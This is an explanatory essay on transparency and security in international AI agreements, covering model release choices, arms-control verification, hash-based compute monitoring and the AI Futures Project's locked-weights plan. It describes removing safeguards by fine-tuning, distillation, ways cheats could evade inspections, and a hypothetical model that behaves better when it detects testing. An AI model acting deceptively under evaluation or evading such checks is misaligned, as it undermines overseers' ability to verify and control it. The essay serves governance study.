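# Open Research, Locked Weights: Transparency and Security in International AI Agreements

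## What parts of an AI system can be published, shared or kept secret?

An international agreement on advanced AI would commit governments to limiting, or at least supervising, the development of the most capable AI systems. Each government would need to check that the others comply, which means letting somebody inspect work that companies and armies would rather keep secret. The public also has a stake, since a dangerous system could hurt people in countries that never signed. The drafters therefore have to decide how open AI development should be, and to whom.

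"Open" covers several separate decisions. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* gives the example of a developer publishing the code that runs a model but keeping the model itself closed. A developer can also publish the model and reveal little about how it was made. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), the benefits and risks of a release depend on exactly which components it combines. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts these components into access to the model itself, material for analysing its risks, and material for replicating it, though these categories overlap considerably. An international agreement needs slightly finer categories: weights, algorithms and code, training data, records of experiments, and access to a running model.

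Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, layers of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. Developers feed the network an immense number of examples, and a training program adjusts the strength of the connections when the network gets something wrong. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Post-training then adapts the model to its intended uses. Compute means the chips and chip time used to train and run models. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch, including compute, data and specialist staff, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

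Suppose a company in one of the signatory countries has just trained a model called Larch. Larch is about as capable as the best models anywhere, and good enough at finding software flaws that a criminal would want it. The company or its government has to decide whether to publish each part of the system, share it or keep it secret.

### Weights

Larch's weights are the numbers learned in training, stored in a very large file. Whoever has the file can run and modify Larch without the company's help or knowledge. If anyone may download the file, Larch has open weights, whether or not the company also publishes its training code and data. People often call such models "open source", which usually overstates what has been released. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves "fully open source" for releases that include everything needed to reproduce the model, including the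 training data. The Open Source Initiative has a looser definition, still contested, that requires a sufficiently detailed description of the training data rather than the data itself.

A holder of the weights can also remove Larch's safeguards. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on a few new examples (fine-tuning) can undo this "with minimal cost and effort", according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). The cost is minimal compared with that of training the model, but for a very large model it may still be out of most people's reach. *When Openness Fails* (2025) gives the example of a licence that lets anyone modify the weights, though hardly anyone has the computing power to do so. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia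 AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, concludes that at the frontier this risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

That is somewhat reassuring, but only one of those actors has to remove the safeguards. As Tse and colleagues also point out, people can share a version of the model without safeguards like any other, and its users then need only enough compute to run it.

Nobody can take a model's weights back once they are published. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues think would stop many casual misusers, but a motivated person will find a copy elsewhere. Licence terms don't help much either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models even though the licence explicitly prohibited it. If the company keeps Larch's weights closed now, it can still publish them next year. Closed weights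 can be stolen, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

### Algorithms and code

Algorithms are the methods for building and training a model: its architecture, the training recipe, and the code that carries these out. A stranger who receives Larch's algorithms doesn't have Larch. He has instructions for making something like it, and to follow them he needs data, engineers and above all compute. For a sense of what the front-runners have, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its budget for 2025. (That money pays for serving customers as well as for research.)

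Algorithmic progress means improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less computation, or more capability for the same computation. Suppose Larch's recipe reaches a given level of capability with half the compute of the previous best one. A group with 10,000 chips that adopts the recipe can then train, in the same time, a model that would previously have required 20,000. This matters most to a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from an agreement's inspectors, whether by a party to the agreement or by an outsider. Such a project probably can't buy chips in bulk without being noticed, so it has a strong reason to seek methods that need fewer of them.

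How much a recipient gets also depends on what counts as "publishing the algorithms". Firms often release a technical paper and a model card (a short description of a model and its uses), but *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) finds that these are typically not enough to replicate the model. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) calls for developers to release all the code used to process the data and to train, run and test the model, including libraries. An agreement that only declared algorithms public would not settle whether developers had to release a paper, the complete code or something in between.

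Released code is as hard to recall as released weights. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed more than 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding tool, when it uploaded a new version to a public software registry with a file that revealed the code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026) found copies still online after Anthropic had tried to remove them. The code was for the software around a model, so anyone who rebuilt the tool still needed a model to use with it. Training methods are, if anything, harder to contain, because a researcher can remember a good idea and take it elsewhere.

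### Training data

A recipient of Larch's training data could search it for private information, copyrighted text or dangerous material, and get some idea of why Larch behaves as it does. The recipient could not recreate Larch from the data alone, a limit that the Digital Public Goods Alliance and UNICEF also recognize in a scheme described in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). Recreating the model would also take the training code and the compute.

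Data is useful to a competitor, particularly one who already has the algorithms. Özcan and colleagues note that outsiders need both code and data to reproduce a model from scratch, so a developer who publishes all of Larch's algorithms but withholds the data has kept back something they need. A rival can gather his own text from the internet, but collecting, filtering and labelling it takes a lot of labour, and developers now also use synthetic data, which takes some compute to generate with other models. A released dataset is as hard to recall as any other released file. Publishing data can also harm the people whose private details are in it, and Solaiman lists privacy and consent, along with intellectual property, among developers' reasons for withholding it.

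### Records of experiments

Larch's developers built it after a long series of attempts in which they tested ideas on small models, abandoned most of the ideas, and kept logs of the results. The usual definitions of open-source AI are based on weights, code, data and documentation, and the logs are easily overlooked. They may be more valuable to a rival than the finished recipe because they also show which approaches to avoid.

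*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses company accounts to roughly estimate what share of three companies' research compute spending went into the final training runs of released models. For OpenAI in 2024, it was 9.6% of about $5 billion. The shares for two much smaller Chinese companies were of the same order, at 22.6% of $141 million for MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million for Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released.

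If Larch's company spent $1 billion on research compute and divided it as OpenAI did, about $96 million would go to the final run and $904 million to everything else. A rival with complete records could avoid spending some of the $904 million, but not all of it. He would still have to get the recipe working on his own chips, and the logs might mention synthetic datasets but wouldn't contain them.

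It is less clear whether followers save this much. If they did, their final runs should take up a larger share of their budgets than the leader's do. MiniMax's share fits that prediction but Z.ai's barely does, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. They also note that knowledge spreads in less detailed forms than a full log, such as rumours, published papers, or the news that something is possible. Nobody can withdraw this knowledge once a competitor has it.

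### Access to a running model

The company can also let people use Larch while keeping the weights on its own machines. Users send requests and receive answers. Bengio and colleagues distinguish several grades of this access: use through a single application, use from the customer's own software, and permission to fine-tune a copy that the company continues to host. Monitored access means use of a model on its host's computers, under rules, with some record or check of what the user does. The user needs an account and some money, and the host supplies the compute.

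This is the only one of the five kinds of disclosure that the company can largely reverse. It can close an account, repair a fault for all users at once, or withdraw Larch altogether. But it can't recall answers already given, and in bulk these are valuable for distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" by feeding it the teacher's outputs. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude models for this purpose. So customers who ask enough questions can copy some of a model's ability even if its weights are perfectly guarded.

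Access to a hosted model can also be too limited for honest users. Some safety research requires looking at the network's internals, and Tse and colleagues observe that an ordinary connection doesn't allow this.

### Who sees it, and what could go wrong

The company now has five decisions to make about Larch, and the answer to each depends on the audience. A rival government wants evidence that Larch's makers have kept to the agreement, but it might be cheating on the agreement itself. Selected auditors, who might be inspectors from both sides or outside scientists, can examine material on the company's premises without owning a copy. The public includes independent researchers, journalists, competitors and anyone running a covert project, and anything released to the public reaches every rival government the same day.

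Here is how three policies would treat Larch. The middle one is roughly what the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed.

| Part of Larch | Ordinary open-weight release | Published research, locked weights | Inspection by governments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone can download them | No copies outside guarded sites | No copies outside guarded sites |
| Algorithms and code | Code for running the model is public, most of the rest private | Public | Auditors only |
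| Training data | Private | Partly public | Auditors only |
| Records of experiments | Private | Mostly public | Auditors only |
| Running model | Anyone with the chips, unmonitored | Monitored access for the public | Monitored access for the public |

None of these policies is simply "open" or "closed". An ordinary open-weight release publishes the finished model but keeps most of the research behind it secret. The policy in the middle column does nearly the opposite.

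Which is safer depends on the danger. One danger is misuse by small groups, such as criminals or terrorists, who could never train Larch but could do damage with it. They would gain a great deal from weights without safeguards and very little from a training recipe. How much they would gain from the weights depends on how far Larch is ahead of the models they can already download. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that closed models were less than a year ahead. Another danger is a covert project, which would have chips and engineers and could therefore use nearly everything on the list. Algorithms and experimental records would save it computation, and with the weights it would not need to train a first model.

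The remaining danger is loss of human control over AI, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Openness could reduce or increase this danger. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of open-weight risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse than closed release does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it separately from open-weight misuse and connects it with developers who use AI systems to automate their own safety work and oversight. This automation happens inside the company before any release, and locking the weights does not show outsiders whether it is going well. But if published methods let more groups build systems as capable as Larch, more groups could lose control of one.

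A ban on open weights may look pointless if algorithms spread anyway, because a determined government could train its own Larch from the published recipe. Publishing the recipe may also look reckless if proliferation is dangerous enough to justify the ban.

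## Why does checking an AI agreement expose secrets?

Governments faced this problem long before AI. Rival states spend enormous sums arming against each other when they could often have negotiated the same outcome and kept the money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom negotiate such agreements because inspections reveal more than whether a state is cheating. Each side fears the other will cheat in secret, and a government that isn't cheating could prove it by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons also learn how one might attack the base.

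### Two conditions for a deal

Their model has two states: a builder, which might arm, and a watcher, which worries that it will.

In each period, the watcher either offers terms or takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or a build-up of its own. The builder decides whether to admit inspectors and accept the terms, and then whether to invest secretly in arms. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, the watcher knows at once and has to offer better terms. If it fails, the watcher still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors are present.

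A deal works only if cheating doesn't pay. Let S be what the two sides save by avoiding arms and conflict, all of which the watcher could offer as a reward for compliance. Let G be what the builder gains from being newly armed instead of caught and punished. Ignoring the small discount for waiting a period, the builder complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the chance of losing the reward multiplied by its size, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating. Suppose G is 100, S is 20 and k is 2. If secret arming succeeds 10% of the time, the profit is 8, and the watcher has to detect at least a third of failed attempts. If it succeeds 20% of the time, the profit is 18, and the required detection rate rises to 87.5%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum detection rate the transparency requirement.

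The security requirement sets a maximum on how much inspectors can see. What they see also helps the watcher in a fight, and beyond some point the watcher would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned. The builder foresees this and keeps the inspectors out. If the builder can safely tolerate inspections that detect half of all failed attempts, a deal is possible in the first example but not in the second.

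In the model, if inspections revealed only whether the builder was cheating, the two sides would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, shows how negotiators can reduce the trade-off between transparency and security. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but the missiles covered by the treaty were small and travelled on mobile launchers, so the treaty needed inspectors. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would expose stealth technology and industrial processes to Soviet spies.

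In the second round the Americans asked for access to only one production facility. They also devised a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving the factory without revealing details of permitted ones. As a result, according to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked American output in Utah.

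Besides better inspection technology, another reason was that Soviet leaders had decided their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The severity of the trade-off therefore depends partly on who is judging it. Vaynman's later book argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

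### What each check catches and gives away

The best evidence of what a company trained is the code and data it used, which are often the very secrets it wants to protect. In missile inspections, the secrets were mostly near the thing inspectors wanted to see rather than part of it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into checking that declared uses of compute are what their owners claim and checking that there are no undeclared uses. A cheat will exploit whichever check is weaker. Suppose the government of Larch's home country has promised that nobody there will train a more capable model without the other signatories' consent.

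The least revealing check is for each government to declare how many AI chips it has and where they are. The others compare this with sales records, satellite images and their own intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China, and would verify its limits on training by tracking chips. Counting helps because the supply is finite. If a country has bought 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for 95,000, a covert project has at most 5,000 of them, plus any made in secret. Even 5,000 chips is a lot, since Baker and colleagues count thousands of high-end chips running for months as large-scale development.

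A declaration doesn't show what the chips are doing, and it reveals the country's total compute and the locations of its data centres, which an enemy could use as a target list. In their 2025 Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect armies to object to this. They suggest that monitoring hardware could work even inside containers at undisclosed locations.

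Inspectors who visit a site can count the chips and look for undeclared cables, and they might find a second hall of chips behind the declared one. They can't see what the chips did last month, though, and the host can use chips to answer customers' questions during the visit, then switch them back to training that night. The visit also exposes the building's layout, cooling and networking, and whatever is next door. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military installations.

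Even the number of inspections can be hard to agree on. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven.

To find out what the chips did, inspectors need records of workloads, meaning which programs ran, on which chips and when. These could expose a training run that Larch's company had declared as customer service. The more detailed the records, the more else they expose. A power meter reveals little, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) concerns checks based on the electric current that chips draw. But Baker and colleagues warn that small violations could fall within such a sensor's margin of error. Network taps, which copy the data passing along a cable, reveal much more. If that data is unencrypted, it could include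 customers' conversations, training data and much of the recipe for Larch.

Some cheating doesn't show up in these records. A manager might tell a team to omit a worrying test result, or describe a banned experiment as routine maintenance. Auditors who work at the company every day could attend meetings, talk to staff and ask why a project suddenly stopped. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes comparatively easy to set up because they need no new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

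Resident auditors also remember what they see. An engineer who spends six months at Larch's company will go home knowing which ideas worked, even if he never copies a file.

Some auditors may be spies. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated United Nations inspection teams in Iraq and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces even after Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, and American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons. A neutral inspectorate would avoid the trade-off if both governments trusted it to report violations and keep everything else secret, but that trust could be hard to earn because the inspectors in Iraq were also supposed to be neutral.

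Letting auditors see all the code would expose the most secrets, but it would also let them check rules about how developers build AI, as well as how much compute they use. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes one possible rule, that AI systems must reason in a form humans can follow. An auditor could look for violations in a model's architecture, which can't be seen by counting chips. The auditor would still need workload records to know that the chips had run this code and not another version.

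When a rival's auditors check compliance, they see Larch's algorithms. If those algorithms are more efficient, the rival government can use them to get more out of its own chips. Publishing the research would give everyone else the same help.

### Proving a fact without showing the workload

The INF sensor answered one question about a missile and concealed the rest. Privacy-preserving verification is an attempt to do this for computing. Suppose Larch's company declares that its chips spent March serving customers, and a rival government suspects a secret training run. Combining the designs of Harack and colleagues and Cankaya, a check would go roughly as follows:

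1. Throughout March, network taps compute a hash of the data entering and leaving the data centre. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file. The rival gets the hashes and the company keeps the data.
2. In April the rival picks some of the hashes at random and asks the company for the data behind them.
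3. The company sends the data to a sealed facility that both sides have inspected. Computers there recalculate the hashes, so the company can't substitute a more innocent version.
4. The computers repeat the declared work and compare the results with what the company's chips sent out.
5. Only an answer in an agreed format leaves the facility, such as "the sample matches the declaration".

Random checks are much better at finding a large hidden project than a single forbidden request. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of catching at least one false record as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the share of records that are false and k is the number checked. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks will catch the company 96% of the time, whether it has a million records or a trillion. If only one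 in a million is false, the same number of checks will catch it about 0.3% of the time.

The rival also has to trust the devices that compute the hashes, and the company has to trust that these devices don't leak anything else. Modern chips are so complex that neither side can easily rule out a hidden back door. Cankaya and colleagues address this by splitting the optical signal that carries the hashes to the rival, so that the company receives an identical copy and can check that it contains only the correct hashes. Their device also rewrites the parts of the network traffic, including its timing, where the company might otherwise hide a message.

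They haven't built it yet, but they think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration device in a few months. The design assumes that guards and sensors already prevent anyone from carrying data out by another route. It also covers only known data centres. Inside one, it aims to stop the results of a secret workload from getting out, but it doesn't directly stop the workload from running.

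An alternative is to use security features built into the AI chips, which can isolate a program and certify what ran. Some leading chips already have these features, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies this use of them as still needing research and development. It also cites a finding that current versions don't support workloads spread over several chips, which is a serious gap because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips.

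Zero-knowledge proofs would in principle remove the need for a sealed facility. They prove mathematically that a computation was done correctly, and the rival can check them without seeing the private data. According to *OVIG* (2026), they still take a lot of computation and are hard to deploy at scale for routine training of large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a way to check a model's answers with less computation, but its protocol keeps only the weights and internal calculations secret. The architecture is public, so a company using the protocol would have to reveal part of its algorithms.

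In 2025, Harack and colleagues rated rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable at the time but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The same year, Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but expected that states could get round the technical checks until there was substantial further progress. Since then, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* has described a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm with an obvious interest in the idea, and its pilot is far smaller than the 100,000-chip data centres for which Cankaya and colleagues designed their device.

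False alarms could cause trouble even if the equipment works. Cankaya points out that a hash might fail to match because of cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The agreement will soon collapse if the rival treats every mismatch as a violation, but the checks won't deter anyone if it accepts every excuse. Cankaya proposes agreed stages of investigation, each requiring more disclosure than the last. Under that system, an honest company could have to reveal some of its secrets because of a faulty cable.

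The sealed facility can also run only the checks that somebody thought to program into it. If a company invents a dangerous training method that the rules don't mention, its workloads may pass every check.

### Does knowing a rival's position make a race safer?

Each side can also learn from inspections how far ahead or behind it is. Two formal models of technology races give different results on whether this is dangerous.

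*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

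Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake by choosing a level just below s − d, for a payoff of about s − d. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is better whenever s is greater than d/e, so the leader must keep s at or below d/e to stay ahead. With full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 20% for a lead of 0.8 and 80% for a lead of 0.2.

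Averaging over all possible leads, and doing the same calculation for teams that know less, gives these chances of disaster for two teams with full enmity:

| What each team knows | Capability ranges from 0 to 1 | Capability ranges from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 8% |
| Both teams' | 67% | 23% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that information increases the danger. But governments already have some idea of their own capabilities, so the bottom two rows matter most for inspections. In the middle column, learning about the rival doesn't change the danger on average, because the extra danger in close races cancels out the extra safety in lopsided ones. In the last column, it increases the danger considerably. A strong team that knows only its own capability can take full precautions, but it cuts them if it learns that a rival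 is just behind. The percentages shouldn't be taken seriously, because nobody in the model can negotiate, or stop or punish a cheat.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, a small lead only improves a team's odds, and how much depends on how decisive the race is. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Learning a rival's capability helps when it reveals a wide gap and hurts when it reveals a narrow one, but the benefit typically outweighs the harm. On this view, inspectors who report each side's position would usually make the race safer.

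Both models assume that a team's capability stays the same whatever its rival finds out. But if auditors read the leader's code, the follower could copy what they learn and narrow the gap. In the Armstrong model, if copying shrinks a publicly known lead from 0.8 to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 80%. An agreement could prevent this increase by forbidding both sides from cutting their precautions, if inspectors could verify the safety work as well as the chips.

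## How would published research with locked weights work?

If every developer had to publish its research, including its algorithms, inspections would reveal much less, because the rival government would already have most of what its inspectors might learn. But the leading country would be giving its rivals a great deal of valuable research, and someone would still have to guard the weights.

The most detailed proposal of this kind appears in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China jointly regulate advanced AI, delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this course Plan A and describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the aim as slowing superintelligence so that the world is ready when it comes.

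### What the rules have to achieve

The project sets three requirements for any transparency rules. The first is that the United States and China can check each other's compliance without relying on trust. Each government therefore has to see how the other country's developers use their compute, but not necessarily their algorithms.

The second is that weights are secure against hostile states as well as ordinary criminals. The project doesn't think a theft would necessarily be fatal, but it expects this level of security to be needed once AI systems are as capable as top human experts.

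Third, the public can keep using the most advanced models. The project considers this perhaps the most important form of transparency, since people learn much more about a model by using it than by reading its test results.

Public use makes the weights harder to guard. A government could protect Larch best by keeping a single copy in a vault, but then nobody could use it. To serve millions of customers, Larch has to run on many chips, and the machines that run it need copies of the weights. Plan A therefore separates the data centres where companies develop models from inference data centres, which run finished models to produce answers for customers.

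### Four options

The project describes four sets of rules that it thinks could meet all three requirements.

| Option | Who sees the research | What may leave the research site | Does new training continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone, with a few exceptions such as the weights and much of the training data | Nearly all algorithms, code and documentation, at a limited speed; weights, but only to inference data centres | Yes |
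| Filtered transparency | Researchers and American and Chinese auditors; the public gets redacted reports | Reports that both governments approve; the researchers themselves; weights, but only to inference data centres | Yes |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who stay on the site | Weights, but only to inference data centres | Yes |
| A halt to large-scale research | There is none to see; inspectors check chips and buildings | Nothing new | No |

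Under filtered transparency, the researchers and their chips are inside a guarded boundary. Information can enter freely, and the auditors write reports on topics such as what the newest models can do. How much the public learns depends on how much of each report the governments black out. This option resembles total transparency if they redact very little and algorithmic security if they redact a great deal. In either case, the project expects most leaks of algorithms to come through researchers, who go home from time to time.

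Algorithmic security would stop those leaks by requiring researchers and auditors to live at the site, unable to leave or send messages out. Auditors couldn't even send out reports, because a report might conceal other information. Everyone outside would have to trust auditors who couldn't tell them what was going on. The staff would presumably have to stay until their knowledge was out of date, which could take years.

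A halt avoids the problem because nobody discovers new large-scale methods that could leak. Governments could enforce it by declaring their chips and inspecting each other's buildings, without reading any code. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a similar agreement. The AI Futures Project places a halt in a separate strategy, Plan S, though the project's scenario also includes a halt of about six months in 2029.

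The project recommends total research transparency because it is more worried about bad regulation than about covert projects. If the research is public, outsiders can check a developer's safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under filtered transparency, a fairly small group would have to find every mistake in the safety case.

The project also doubts that secrecy would work. Keeping algorithms from the most capable states would require SL5, the highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and the project calls this "incredibly difficult". Its very rough guess is that nearly half of algorithmic progress would leak even under filtered transparency, compared with about two thirds under total transparency.

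Plan A's main remedy for leaks is to have fewer new algorithms. The two governments tightly limit how fast companies improve their algorithms, while the stock of chips continues to grow. This helps because a covert project can copy a published algorithm but not a chip.

This choice is controversial. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would instead restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, though more slowly because there would be less compute. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that Plan A accumulates "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, governments and companies could quickly use a much larger stock of chips for the research it had held back.

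### Inside a research data centre

Suppose the two governments have adopted the preferred option, and Larch's company wants to train a successor, Larch 2.

The company has to do this in a research and development (R&D) data centre, where the rules allow training runs and experiments. Each R&D data centre is a campus where several companies own and operate their own data centres. American and Chinese auditors use monitoring devices to make sure that every company's machines record what they do.

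The records go into two internal databases. One is opaque, meaning that nobody inside or outside the company can look at its contents directly. It holds the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes while working), some of the training data and some of the training settings. Larch 2's engineers could write its training code, start the run and test the result, but they could never open the file of weights.

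The other internal database is transparent and holds everything else, including all the code, the prompts researchers give to AI systems, and the systems' chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before they answer). Researchers inside the campus boundary can read it directly, but those outside, including the company's own staff at headquarters, have to ask for what they want, as the public does.

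Whatever they receive also goes into a third, public database, which records all the information that enters or leaves the campus, including researchers' interactions with the machines. If an engineer at headquarters asks for a graph of Larch 2's errors during training, competitors can see it too. If a journalist asks an AI system on the campus to search the internal records and write a short report on some line of research, anyone can read the report.

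So "total" transparency means that people can get almost any record by asking for it. Not all the records are online, and one that nobody asks for may never leave the campus.

### One megabyte a second

The project would limit the information leaving an R&D data centre to about 1 megabyte a second, as extra protection for the opaque database and especially the weights.

Suppose Larch 2's weights fill two terabytes (2 million megabytes). At the full rate, the file would take 2 million seconds to leave, or about 23 days. Anthropic's 500,000 leaked lines of code, at 40 characters a line, would fill 20 megabytes and leave in 20 seconds. These calculations are illustrative and don't come from the project. The limit hinders theft of the weights because they are large, but it does almost nothing to stop algorithms from leaking, and isn't meant to under this option.

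The 23-day transfer time helps only if auditors notice an unexplained transfer and stop it before it finishes. For a model a tenth of the size, they would have little more than two days.

The limit can't be the only defence, because Larch 2's weights have to leave the campus legitimately to reach the inference data centres. They travel over a separate, much faster channel, and both that channel and the copies at the data centres need their own protection.

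The limit also restricts openness. Suppose 100,000 AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) are doing research on the campus, and each writes 200 characters a second. Together they produce 20 megabytes a second, 20 times the limit, so the public could read any particular record but never all of them.

The project would ration the space with a continuous auction. The winner would choose what leaves next, and the public database would receive a free copy. The project expects companies and others to request nearly all the algorithms at once, which is plausible because algorithms are short and valuable.

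The auction might work less well for records that are important to the public but worth little to any one buyer. If a university pays for the full logs of a worrying experiment, everyone else can read them for free, so each interested group has a reason to wait for another to pay. A small charity would also be bidding against some of the richest companies in the world. An agreement could deal with this by reserving some of the bandwidth for auditors and independent researchers.

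### What outsiders could do

Members of the public could also buy compute on the campus and run experiments there, with the same access as the companies' researchers. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, by a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, explains the principle that, to a first approximation, anyone can see what an AI researcher can see and run the same experiments, including fine-tuning.

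Suppose a professor suspects that Larch 2 behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. As a customer, she could only send it questions. On the campus, she could buy chip time and test several checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training) to find out when the behaviour began. She could also fine-tune one to see whether the behaviour goes away. Her results would be public, but she wouldn't get a copy of the weights.

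She would still have to pay for the chips. A university might afford a few fine-tuning experiments, but it could hardly afford to train a rival to Larch 2, so the companies would probably still run most of the large experiments. Outsiders could at least read the results and repeat the cheaper experiments.

### From the campus to the customer

After training, Larch 2 moves to inference data centres, which may run only models on an approved list. Customers can send any request, but the data centres can release only verified outputs of approved models, so that nobody can extract the weights by disguising them as an ordinary answer.

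Inspectors would verify the outputs with network taps and repeated computations, as in Cankaya's system. That system is also meant to distinguish inference from training and to enforce a list of approved models.

The AI Futures Project would also remove the fast network connecting the racks of chips. Large-scale training normally relies on this network to pass very large updates between racks, but engineers could probably rewrite inference software to work without it. The remaining network would also need a speed limit.

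Some of these checks are easier when research is public. If the inspectors' side owns the computers that repeat the work, those computers might leak the company's algorithms. This is a serious objection under filtered transparency or algorithmic security, but under total transparency most of those algorithms are already public. The computers could still leak the weights and customers' private messages, so they would need strict limits on what they send out.

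AI systems that do AI research would stay on the campus, under tighter controls, rather than move to the inference data centres. They need direct access to the campus's chips. Guards would physically carry some records of customers' use back to the campus for safety researchers to study, while other uses would leave no record.

### What nobody has tried

Nobody has built a campus like this, and some of the equipment doesn't exist yet. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists unresolved questions, such as whether the signal would need amplifying after the taps split it and whether factories could make enough taps in time. He recommends starting with a demonstration at a site that does only inference.

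Amodo, the firm behind the one-rack pilot, has assessed 17 pieces of engineering that the plan's network checks need, and rated most of them not started or not on track. One is a way to prove that a rack's memory has been wiped, so that hidden work can't build up there. In an early test, the proof took about 24 hours. One of Plan A's designers thinks moving the storage drives outside the racks could cut that to about 43 minutes. It is also unclear how much the network limits would slow a secret training run in a full-sized data centre, because researchers have done little large-scale training under such limits.

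Somebody has to decide which data and settings belong in the opaque database, and better hardware won't solve that problem. Larch's company would have an interest in hiding anything embarrassing there. An outsider who wanted to know whether the company had trained Larch 2 to favour its owners would want to see the training data. An AI system might be able to search the hidden data for her and report what it found, but she would have to trust that system when she may be trying to find out whether such systems can be trusted. An older, better understood model could do some of the searching.

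A reader of *AI 2040* points out in a comment that locking new weights does nothing about the many open-weight models people already have copies of. A newly published technique might make one of those models dangerously capable. Nobody can rule this out in advance, because it depends on what researchers discover, but Plan A's limits on algorithmic progress would make it less likely.

Planned Obsolescence calls total research transparency "a very tall order" because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. It expects that governments will most likely have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

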